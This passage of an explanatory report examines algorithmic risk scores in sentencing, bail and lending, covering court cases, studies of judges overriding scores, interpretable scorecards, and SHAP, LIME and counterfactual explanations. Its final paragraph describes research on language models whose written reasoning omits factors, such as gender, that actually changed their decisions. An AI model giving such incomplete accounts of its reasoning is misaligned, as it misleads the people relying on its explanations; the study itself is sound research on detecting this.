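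The court also required written warnings in any sentencing report that includes the score. Judges must be told that the formula is secret, that the score rests on group data, and that some studies have raised the question of whether it rates minority defendants as high risk too often. They must also be told that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin's population and that its developer had designed it for decisions made after sentencing. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

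OxRec shows the weakness in the court's reasoning about accuracy. A Dutch defendant could have confirmed that all thirteen answers were correct and still have received the wrong score, because the mistake was in the calculation. The warnings are also of limited help, because they give a judge reasons to doubt the score but do not indicate how large the error might be or whether this defendant's score is too high or too low.

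Secrecy remains a problem in US courts. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, report that private companies supply most of the tools state governments use. Outside experts can examine some of these tools only if a judge orders it, and only for the length of a trial. In Flores v. Stanford, a federal case in New York, the owners of COMPAS imposed strict confidentiality on the expert witness, so what such an expert learns may not help other defendants. Nguyen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler's proposal that courts let defendants see how a tool works but order them not to share the information. This would protect the company from its competitors and still let the defence look for errors.

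### PATTERN and its yearly checks

The US federal prison system uses a score called PATTERN, which estimates whether a prisoner will be arrested again or returned to prison within three years of release. Prisoners can earn time credits by taking part in programmes, but they can normally use the credits to leave prison early only if PATTERN rates them as minimum or low risk. A score that is too high can therefore keep someone in prison longer.

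The First Step Act of 2018, which led to the tool, requires the Justice Department to review and validate it every year. The reviewers must compare how often prisoners with the same risk rating reoffend across demographic groups, which is in effect a check of calibration by group. The department must reduce any unwarranted differences as far as possible.

In January 2020, before the tool's first full revalidation, the department removed two inputs that critics considered unfair: age at first arrest or conviction, and whether a person had surrendered voluntarily to begin the sentence. The revalidation published in December 2021 disclosed mistakes in how earlier versions had calculated scores. It also found that the scales for reoffending of any kind tended to overestimate the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners, and to underestimate that of Native American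 prisoners. The department introduced a corrected version and, in 2022, new thresholds between the risk categories.

The yearly reviews found calculation errors within about two years, whereas OxRec's errors lasted seven years. The reviews have been less effective at reducing differences between groups. A new threshold that applies to everyone can make more Black prisoners eligible for early release, but it doesn't change the scores, so any score that overstated Black prisoners' risk relative to white prisoners' will still do so. The reviews also have the usual weakness of counting arrests rather than crimes.

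## Do human decision-makers correct a biased score?

Institutions that use scores often answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. The Dutch government defended OxRec this way, and a section of the Code of Virginia, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool*, reserves decisions on detention, sentencing and parole for the judge or other responsible official. This safeguard works only if that person departs from the score in the right cases. People can fail to do so because of automation bias (accepting a computer's advice without checking it against other information) or selective override (rejecting the advice more readily for some groups than for others). Studies of real courts have found little automation bias but a good deal of selective override.

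### Broward County before and after COMPAS

In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than ten thousand court records from before and after Broward County introduced COMPAS, to see how often judges sentenced people to confinement. Judges confined people with low scores much less often than they had confined comparable people before, and people with high scores much more often. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between the two groups widened.

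Judges can produce this result even if they treat defendants with the same score alike. In ProPublica's Broward data, COMPAS rated 65% of white defendants and 41% of Black defendants as low risk. Suppose a low score cuts the chance of confinement by 10 percentage points and any other score raises it by 5. The confinement rate then falls by 4.8 points for white defendants (0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 5) but by only 1.2 points for Black defendants, so the gap grows by 3.6 points.

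The study compares two periods, so other changes in Broward's courts could explain part of the overall fall. But a general shift towards leniency would not explain why judges became harsher on people with high scores, so the scores probably influenced them.

### Unequal use of the same advice in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people just below and just above the score threshold for a recommendation to divert them from incarceration, who differ little in other ways. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, although they followed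 fewer than half of the recommendations for diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac then compared offenders who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the courts adopted the tool. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because judges jailed fewer people with low scores and more people with high ones. If the score had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend, this shift should have reduced crime, but they found no robust evidence that it did. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) also reports no detectable gain in public safety.

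Part of the reason was age. Young people reoffend more often, so they get higher scores, but judges have long regarded them as less to blame. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by 4. These judges had another aim, which the score did not take into account, so they were not necessarily misjudging risk.

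Judges' use of discretion was less defensible with regard to race. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparity across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate one. Disparity did increase in the courts where the score had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

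Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a more favourable study, by the management scientist Yi-Jen Ho, of over 50,000 convictions in Virginia. When the tool recommended an alternative such as probation, low-risk offenders' chance of staying out of jail and prison rose by 16% in drug cases, 11% in fraud cases and 6% in larceny cases. These increases are compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall change, since judges could have jailed fewer people with low scores and more with high ones.

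Ho also concluded that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. About 14% of people reoffended when the judge accepted a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with 25.71% when the judge chose incarceration instead. But the people judges jailed may have seemed more dangerous for reasons the score left out. If so, the higher rate suggests that some of the overrides were justified. Jail itself is unlikely to have caused the higher rate, because Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration in Virginia reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

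On race, Ho's findings resemble theirs. Judges rejected recommendations for an alternative punishment more often when the offender was Black. Similar Black offenders were 6% less likely than white offenders to get one, and their jail terms were a month longer on average. New York City's judges don't follow release recommendations consistently across races either, according to research that Shang (2025) summarises in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*

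### The fall in disparity in federal recommendations

The federal courts are a more encouraging example. Before a hearing, pretrial officers recommend whether a judge should detain or release a defendant, and the judge agrees 87% of the time. Since 2009 the officers have been able to use a score called the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA). Lowenkamp, Skeem and Montoya (2024), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations*, analysed 653,643 cases from October 2004 to March 2024. For each month they divided the rate at which officers recommended detention for Black defendants by the rate for white defendants. According to the fitted trend, this ratio fell from 1.68 to 1.17.

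Officers were 68% more likely to recommend detention for a Black defendant at the start, and 17% more likely at the end. The study's headline figure, a 75% fall in disparity, is the drop from 68% to 17%. The ratio itself fell by 30%, from 1.68 to 1.17.

The researchers looked for a break in the trend at two dates to see whether the tool might have contributed. In October 2011, officers for the first time completed the score before the hearing in more than half of cases. The disparity ratio had been rising slightly until then, but it dropped by about 0.08 and continued to fall. In July 2014, completing the score became part of officers' official workload, but this brought no further significant change.

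This method, called interrupted time series analysis, can show that disparity began to fall at about the time officers took up the tool, but not that the tool caused the fall. Because the tool went into use nationwide, there was no comparison group, and any other change in policy or charging around 2011 could have produced the same break. Lowenkamp and colleagues say that their study does not support causal conclusions. They also cite a 40% fall in the racial disparity in state imprisonment between 2000 and 2020, which suggests that broader changes were under way. Lowenkamp helped develop the tool, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

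The ratio can also fall because officers recommend detention for more people. Suppose they recommend it for 40% of white defendants and 60% of Black defendants, a ratio of 1.5. If both shares rise by 20 points, the ratio drops to 1.33, although the gap is still 20 points and more people of both races face detention. Federal detention rates rose during the study to more than two-thirds of defendants. The break in 2011 remained when the researchers adjusted for this rise and for the types of charge, but the 75% figure is not adjusted for either.

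Lowenkamp and colleagues suggest that the score may have corrected the officers' decisions by giving them more structure and making the officers rely less on criminal history. So even if the tool did reduce disparity, that would not be an example of people correcting a biased score.

### Trials that showed the score to only some judges

Randomised trials can separate the effect of a score from other changes because chance determines whether the judge sees the score. Researchers in Wisconsin and Utah ran such trials with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to estimate the risk of a new arrest or a missed court date. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes the Wisconsin trial, in which judges chose between cash bail and release without a deposit.

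*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that judges in the trial who saw the PSA followed its recommendation 70% of the time. It also reports that their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. This was true across race and sex. Preliminary data in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) had suggested that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky. The trial had 1,891 cases, so it could have missed a small effect.

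Judges who follow 70% of recommendations would have made many of the same decisions anyway, so that figure doesn't measure the recommendations' influence. The Utah trial measured it by comparing decisions made with and without them. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases, in about two-thirds of which the PSA recommended release without cash bail. By the trial's counts, judges released 20% of these defendants without cash bail when they could not see the recommendation and 28% when they could. Seeing it therefore changed about one in twelve of these decisions. Judges who saw a recommendation of release still required cash bail in 72% of cases.

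### Are the overrides any good?

Frequent overrides would be a good sign if judges ignored only the worst recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether they do, using a large mid-Atlantic city that assigns bail judges to cases almost at random. For each judge, they compared the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again with the estimated share if the algorithm had released the same proportion of people. Holding the release rate fixed matters because a strict judge will have fewer failures than a lenient one, whatever their skill.

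Ninety percent of the judges got worse outcomes by overriding the algorithm than they would have by following it. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges were as experienced as the others and released similar proportions of defendants, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and court records showed that they overreacted to out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for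 a serious violent offence, they also became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

### Do people notice a biased model?

Lenders' staff often have less freedom than judges to ignore a model. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's research centre that tested whether banking and human resources professionals would resist a discriminatory model. The 1,411 participants, half of them from banking, chose one applicant from each pair for a loan or a job. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a model that used gender and nationality, and others had advice from a model that did not. The bankers' pay depended on how much money a chosen applicant had returned in an earlier game.

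Participants were equally likely to follow the fair and the discriminatory model. They followed neither very closely, choosing the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time even when the grades were two steps apart, but the discriminatory model still biased their choices. Without AI, participants had favoured women. The fair model removed this preference. The discriminatory model, which favoured men, replaced it with a bias against women and also led participants to discriminate against Italian applicants.

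The researchers had warned participants that relying on the discriminatory model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how gender and nationality affected each grade. Every participant with AI advice saw such an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. They had a financial reason to follow the advice, because following either model would have earned most of them more than their own choices did. A bank employee may face a similar conflict if a biased model is profitable.

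Laboratory studies of criminal justice scores have also found that people make limited use of advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which people who saw an algorithm's prediction became more accurate but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The advice lowered false positive rates for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. In another experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice.

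Explanations have not reliably solved this problem. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which explanations made people more willing to accept advice but no more accurate. *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* found no support for the idea that changing how officials see a score would give it more influence on release recommendations.

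Daish and colleagues tried a different kind of explanation, a chart showing how biased the model was and which inputs contributed to the bias. They asked 48 members of the public to make parole decisions without AI, with AI advice, and with AI advice and the chart. Accuracy stayed at about 60%, but the difference between each participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates shrank. The researchers attribute this to the explanations, but participants also made more decisions in each condition than in the one before, which alone would shrink the measured gap. The last row of the table assumes that every decision has a 60% chance of being right, whatever the candidate's race.

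| | No AI | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per racial group | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Average gap in accuracy by race | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

The study counted every gap as positive, whichever group it favoured, so chance gaps in opposite directions could not cancel out. Even an unbiased person would therefore have shown gaps about as large as those in the study. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged the effect of the unequal numbers non-significant, but judging by the table, that effect could account for the whole improvement. The advice and the charts were also simulated, so the experiment is weak evidence that such explanations would help with a real model.

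### Conditions for useful review

Reviewers are most useful when they have relevant information that the model does not use. The best bail judges had such information, and the minority loan officers whose minority borrowers defaulted less often may have had it too. The professionals in the Commission's experiment saw only the information that the model used, so they had little basis for a good override apart from the warning about discrimination.

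Reviewers also need feedback. In a 2018 experiment, members of the public predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, but they learned after each prediction whether it was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this probably explains the result, since people did considerably worse in studies without immediate feedback. Professionals interviewed after the Commission's experiment complained that they did not get enough feedback to judge their own decisions or the AI's. Because of selective labels, a lender can't give officers this feedback on refused applicants, but it can track the loans they approved against the model's advice and tell each officer how those loans turned out.

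Whether people correct a score also depends on their authority to do so, although the evidence for this is thinner. Judges can reject a score, but the bank and personnel staff whom the Commission's researchers interviewed put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. There were only 13 interviewees, so this is suggestive at best. A teacher who cannot arrange more help can do little with the knowledge that a student is at risk. The closest evidence on teachers is indirect. Wisconsin's schools had accurate dropout scores for years, with little or no effect on graduation.

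The case for giving reviewers enough time rests mainly on research in other fields, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite as evidence that workload affects how people respond to automated advice. Utah's judges made bail decisions from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer, so even a judge with plenty of time had few ways to find out what the score had missed.

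## How can an automated decision be explained, and can the explanation be trusted?

An institution can explain an automated decision by using an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each score. It can also use a more complex model and then apply a second method to produce a post-hoc explanation of the result. The best-known of these methods are SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. They can help an applicant understand a refusal, but two accurate explanations of the same refusal can give different reasons, and an accurate explanation doesn't show that the decision was fair.

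### What people need from an explanation

Dana, the fictional loan applicant, wants to know why the lender refused her and what she could change. An auditor wants to know how the model behaves in general, for example how much neighbourhood matters across all 50,000 past loans. A court needs both the facts behind the score and the calculation, so that a defendant can contest them.

An explanation that satisfies one person may be useless to another. England's 2020 grading model was public, and it was easy to work out that Leila, a fictional chemistry student, did not get an A* because none of her school's earlier students had got one. That explanation was accurate and complete, but Leila could not use it to improve her grade because she could not change other people's results.

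Defendants scored by COMPAS had a different problem, because the calculation was secret. Rudin and colleagues cite cases in which mistakes in people's criminal records gave them the wrong COMPAS score, and they had no way to correct it after the decision. They argue that being able to check a score is itself a kind of fairness. It also makes other arguments about fairness easier to settle, since critics and defenders can look at the same formula.

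### A scorecard that anyone can check

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of an interpretable model, a scorecard for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrests above a second, higher threshold | +1 |
| Prior arrests for breaking local ordinances | +1 |
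| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, has 2 points and an estimated risk of 73.1%. If one of those arrests was of somebody else with the same name, he can show that he should have 1 point and an estimate of 50%. He can also criticise the scorecard itself. If he had left prison at 25, he would have had one point fewer and an estimate 23 percentage points lower, but nobody's actual risk falls that much on the day they turn 25.

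An algorithm chose the scorecard's items and points from data, though the result looks like something an expert wrote by hand. Algorithms of this kind look for the model that minimizes the share of past cases it gets wrong plus a penalty for each item. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra item is worth including only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best combination is a hard computing problem, and Rudin warns that the obvious shortcut, rounding the weights of an ordinary regression, tends to give inaccurate scorecards.

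### SHAP: dividing a score among the inputs

In a more complex model, the effect of one input can depend on the others, so no single weight describes it. SHAP deals with this by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula for the share of input *j*:

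φ*j* = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {*j*}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S is any set of inputs without *j*. The sum covers every such set, including the empty one. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's output with only those inputs filled in. The second bracket is the change in the output when *j* is added to the set. The first bracket is a weight that makes the result an average over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

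Suppose a credit model has two inputs and gives these estimates of default:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 5% | 15% |
| Missed payments | 10% | 40% |

A lender wants to explain why an applicant with high debt and missed payments scores 40% when someone with neither scores 5%. Adding missed payments first raises the score by 5 points, and then adding high debt raises it by 30. In the other order, high debt adds 10 points and missed payments add 25. The two orders have equal weight, so missed payments get (5 + 25)/2 = 15 points and high debt gets (10 + 30)/2 = 20 points. These sum to the full 35-point difference.

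Separately, the two problems would add a total of only 15 points. The other 20 come from having both, and the Shapley value assigns half of them to each input. This is a reasonable convention, but an applicant who reads "debt: 20 points" would not learn that high debt adds only 10 points for someone with no missed payments.

The method also needs a rule for filling in inputs that are not in the set, since a model cannot run with blanks. The example took the missing values from a comparison person. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe two other rules. One averages over the values of people who resemble the applicant in the known inputs, and the other draws values without regard to those inputs. The choice of rule can change the shares. The amount of computing grows quickly with the number of inputs, because n inputs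 have 2ⁿ possible sets. Six inputs require 64 runs of the model for each comparison person, and 20 would require about a million, so software often estimates the shares instead of calculating them exactly.

### LIME: a simple model of one neighbourhood

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which the computer scientists Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, describes how a model behaves on data similar to one person's. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the person's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the results, with the copies most like the original counting most. The simple model's weights are the explanation.

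The result depends on how close the copies are to the applicant. For example, a model might estimate the chance of default only from the share of income that goes to debt. Its estimate is 10% for any share up to 30%. Between 30% and 40%, the estimate rises by two percentage points for each extra point of the share, and above 40% it stays at 30%. For an applicant with a share of 35%, copies between 33% and 37% give a slope of 2. Five equally weighted copies at 5%, 20%, 35%, 50% and 65% give a slope of 0.4. Debt looks five times as important in the first explanation as in the second, although the model and the applicant are the same. Because LIME usually makes its copies at random, two runs with the same settings can also give different explanations.

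### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as "With €3,000 less debt, we would have approved your loan." To find one, software searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would produce a favourable decision, holding fixed whatever the person cannot change, such as age. Somebody has to decide how to measure the size of a change, including how one missed payment compares with one year in a job.

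There are usually several possible answers. Any one of these changes would have brought Dana's score from 24% to below the lender's threshold of 20%:

| Input | Dana's value | Value needed for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the last two years | 2 | 1 |
| Share of income that goes to debt | 35% | 27% |
| Years in current job | 4 | 6.4 |
| Neighbourhood with many past defaults | yes | no |

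If the lender mentions only Dana's debt, it tells her something true and useful, but she won't learn that a different neighbourhood alone would also have changed the decision.

Recourse is a way for a person to get a better decision through their own actions. Fang and colleagues cite research arguing that a counterfactual shows people what they need to reach, but not how to reach it. Dana could bring her debt share down to 27% by raising her income by 30%. But if she did this by changing jobs, her years in the job would drop from four to zero, her score would rise to 27%, and the lender would refuse her again even though she had followed its advice. She would then need a debt share below 14%, which would take about two and a half times her current income. Good advice therefore requires knowing how the inputs affect one another, and the scoring model does not contain that information. The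 lender may also have retrained the model by the time she reapplies.

### From attributions to a refusal letter

US lenders must give applicants specific reasons for a refusal or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. To find those reasons, a lender can compare the refused applicant's score with those of one or more approved applicants, divide the difference among the inputs, and state the largest contributions as reasons.

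Dana's lender approved two other fictional applicants, Omar and Eva, who both scored 19%. Omar has no missed payments, a debt share of 55% and one year in his job, and he lives in a neighbourhood like Dana's. Eva has three missed payments, a debt share of 15% and three years in her job, and her neighbourhood has few defaults. The lender's model is a weighted sum, so the Shapley value of each input is its weight multiplied by the difference in that input between the two people being compared.

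| Contribution to Dana's higher score | Compared with Omar | Compared with Eva |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +1.20 | −0.60 |
| Share of income that goes to debt | −0.60 | +0.60 |
| Years in current job | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.00 | +0.40 |
| Total difference | +0.30 | +0.30 |

Dana's problem is missed payments when she is compared with Omar. The numbers are also correct when she is compared with Eva, but then her biggest problem is debt, followed by neighbourhood, and her missed payments count in her favour.

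Sudjianto and Burakov tested how often the main reason given for refusing credit depends on who the applicant is compared with. They trained a boosted-tree model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, on simulated credit records. They then explained each refusal twice by comparing the refused applicant with people who had only just passed, once using 50 chosen at random and once using the 50 most similar to the applicant. The main reason changed for 32% of refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. The researchers knew everyone's true risk because they had designed the simulation, and using it in place of the model's estimates changed the main reason for only 7%.

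In their most striking case, the applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on an account and was using 53% of the available credit on cards and similar accounts. When the applicant was compared with the random group, late payment explained more than the whole difference in scores, and credit use explained none of it because that group also used 53% on average. Everyone in the more similar group had also paid late, but that group used only 27% of its credit, so credit use became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the explanation changed so much.

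The official guidance on Regulation B, the US rule on adverse action notices, describes comparing an applicant either with applicants who only just passed or with all applicants. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) reports that it is also common to compare the applicant with someone who has nearly the best possible value on every input. The average applicant can be a poor basis for comparison. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of Ruth, a credit applicant whose predicted outcome was already better than average. Comparing her with the average would explain why she did well, but she needs to know what is keeping her from being approved.

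Since several comparison groups are defensible, a lender could choose the one that produces the reasons it prefers. This would be harder if the lender had to choose the group in advance and record how often another reasonable group would have changed the main reason.

### The argument for interpretable models

Rudin argues that institutions should not use black-box models, which are secret or too complex to understand, for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model would do. If a post-hoc explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model, so any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation matches the model for 90% of people, it is wrong for the other 10%, and no one can tell which group they are in.

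An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Most recidivism models use age and criminal history but not race. Because both inputs correlate with race, an explanation could reproduce such a model's predictions quite well with the rule that Black defendants will be arrested. A defendant who received that explanation would wrongly conclude that the score used race directly. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it modeled COMPAS scores with a regression that included race.

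Complexity also makes errors more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, so if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of assessments will contain at least one error. Judges may also not realise what a complex score leaves out. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, according to Rudin, who suspects that many judges don't know this. They would see this omission at once on a five-line scorecard.

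In Broward County, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies better to LIME than to SHAP. LIME fits a second model, which can differ from the original. SHAP runs the original model, and the 15 and 20 points in the two-input example are exact. But SHAP loses detail, such as the much larger effect of debt for people who have missed payments, so Rudin's other criticism, that explanations leave out too much, does apply to it.

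Companies that sell scores have a commercial reason to keep them secret, and some argue that secrecy stops people from gaming them. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should improve only if the person becomes a better risk. This is plausible for a credit score that rewards paying bills on time. It is less convincing for fraud checks like those of the Dutch student finance agency, where a student using a false address could have picked one further from the parental home. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more effort and expertise to build, but considers this a small burden compared with the consequences of a flawed decision. Even a simple public formula did not help in the Dutch case of OxRec, where nobody checked the software.

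Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. She also offers a weaker proposal, which would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

### How much accuracy do interpretable models give up?

In 2018 Rudin wrote that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful inputs, the kind that lenders and courts use. On a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by studying an interpretable model to find mistakes in the data and then correcting them.

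Large comparisons since then have been less favourable to the simplest models. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for data in tables, gave its best linear model a rating of 919, against 1,532 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree method. According to the technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point gap on this scale means odds of 10 to 1 that the higher-rated method will beat the other on a dataset, so the linear model would lose to LightGBM about 34 times for each win. The gap in errors was also large. The best method on each dataset had on average 31% less error than the linear model and 8% less than LightGBM. In the results that *TabAbax* published in November 2026, linear models were still at the bottom of 99 methods.

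The gap is smaller but real on credit data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. One of them, TabPFN-3, is a foundation model that learned from a huge number of artificial tables and predicts from a lender's past loans without further training. It ranked borrowers most accurately, with an average AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for the best boosted-tree method. In a separate test on six large datasets in which 15% of borrowers defaulted, its AUC was 0.783, compared with 0.716 for logistic regression, the type of model Dana's lender uses.

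Logistic regression did better in other respects. Across the 14 datasets, its average estimate of the default rate was almost exactly right, while TabPFN-3's was 1.4 percentage points too low. A lender can correct such an error afterwards. When Baesens and colleagues reduced defaults to 0.25% of the loans in the data, logistic regression slightly outperformed boosted trees.

There are also better interpretable models than plain logistic regression. An explainable boosting machine fits a curve for each input and adds up the results, so it can capture nonlinear effects. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as competitive with that of boosted trees on standard datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that an interpretable neural network matched boosted trees on two datasets and fell slightly short on three others. But one of the credit datasets had 120 inputs,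 and a model with 120 curves is much harder to follow than a five-line scorecard.

Rudin's case is therefore stronger for recidivism, where a few rules matched the accuracy of a commercial tool, than for credit, where the simplest models lose some accuracy. How much accuracy a lender would lose by switching to a more flexible interpretable model depends on its data, and Rudin's weaker proposal would require the lender to measure that loss.

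### Why an accurate explanation can still mislead

The three post-hoc methods can disagree about a model even when all are working correctly. One example is an applicant with a debt share of 60%, scored by the model whose estimate rises only between shares of 30% and 40%. LIME with very close copies shows no effect of debt, since a share of 58% or 62% gives the same score. SHAP attributes the entire difference between this applicant and someone with a share of 20% to debt. If the threshold for the estimate is 20%, a counterfactual explanation would be that the applicant needs to reduce the share to 35%. The methods measure different things, but an applicant who saw only the LIME result would conclude that paying off debt would not help.

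Correlated inputs can also make explanations misleading. Sudjianto and Burakov describe a model with two copies of the same late-payment record. Removing either copy changes nothing, so a method that removes one input at a time assigns late payment no importance. The Shapley value gives each copy half the credit, which can also mislead. Suppose late payment contributes 1.2 to a score and debt contributes 0.9, so late payment is the main reason. If the file records late payment in three nearly identical fields, each gets 0.4, and the letter lists debt first.

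In the researchers' simulation, removing one group of inputs at a time left about half of the total evidence about refused applicants unassigned. They recommend treating closely related inputs as one. A card's balance, limit and percentage used belong together, because changing only one of them describes a customer who cannot exist. But an applicant whose letter cites the whole group can't tell whether the balance is too high or the limit too low.

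Explanations may also be worse for some groups. Popoola and Sheppard cite research that found systematically lower explanation quality for demographic minorities. This can happen when a simple model is fitted to imitate a complex one, because the simple model will mostly reflect the largest group. If the two models agree for 95% of the majority and 80% of a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants, people in the minority are four times as likely to get a wrong explanation, even though overall agreement is high, at 93.5%.

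Even a perfectly faithful explanation can hide a proxy. "You live in an area with many past defaults" is a true account of part of Dana's score, but it doesn't reveal that the neighbourhood also carries information about ethnicity. The comparison with Omar left out neighbourhood because he lives in a similar one. To find the proxy, an auditor needs data on who lives where and how the decisions affect each group. Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model treats groups fairly, because fairness depends on causes that the model's inputs and outputs don't reveal. People who want to conceal discrimination can also manipulate explanations.

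### Do fair predictions lead to fair recourse?

In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) tested whether making a lender's decisions fairer also makes its advice to refused applicants fairer. They used five datasets about credit and income, three types of model and three ways of finding counterfactuals. They calculated 3,357 counterfactuals for refused applicants, measured how far each one was from the applicant's real data on a scale from 0 to 1, and checked whether the distances were larger for the disadvantaged group.

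Making decisions fairer did not reliably make recourse fairer. One correction gave more weight in training to underrepresented combinations of group and outcome. With logistic regression on Taiwanese credit card data, it raised the approval rate for good borrowers who were women from 73% to 91% of the rate for men. But averaged over the study, the disadvantaged groups' extra distance to approval grew from 0.0076 to 0.0121.

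Both gaps are small. The measure also counts any gap in the other direction as zero, so chance differences push the average up. The smallest dataset provided only 14 refused applicants from the disadvantaged group. The paper favours another correction, which adds or removes training examples near the threshold, but this sometimes overcorrected. In the income data, it made women with a favourable true outcome up to 1.77 times as likely to get a favourable prediction as men with the same outcome.

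The method used to find counterfactuals made a clearer difference than the type of model. One method matched each refused applicant with the most similar person in the data who had received a favourable outcome. It gave disadvantaged groups significantly longer routes to such an outcome, probably because the data held fewer successful examples similar to them. A method that constructed new combinations of inputs almost eliminated the gap. Cavus and Yardimci therefore show that unequal advice can come from the explanation software as well as from the lending model.

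The mortgage study by Fang and colleagues also suggests this, because the rejected women needed larger changes than the rejected men, even though women and men in the data had similar credit scores and almost identical default rates. Everyone in the study had received a mortgage, so the rejections were only model outputs.

### Do language models state their real reasons?

A language model can explain a decision by writing out its reasoning first, but that reasoning may leave out something that affected the decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on loan applications, university admissions and job applications. For each factor that might matter, such as gender or writing style, they made two versions of every application that were meant to differ only in that factor. They looked for factors that changed decisions significantly but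 that the models cited in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

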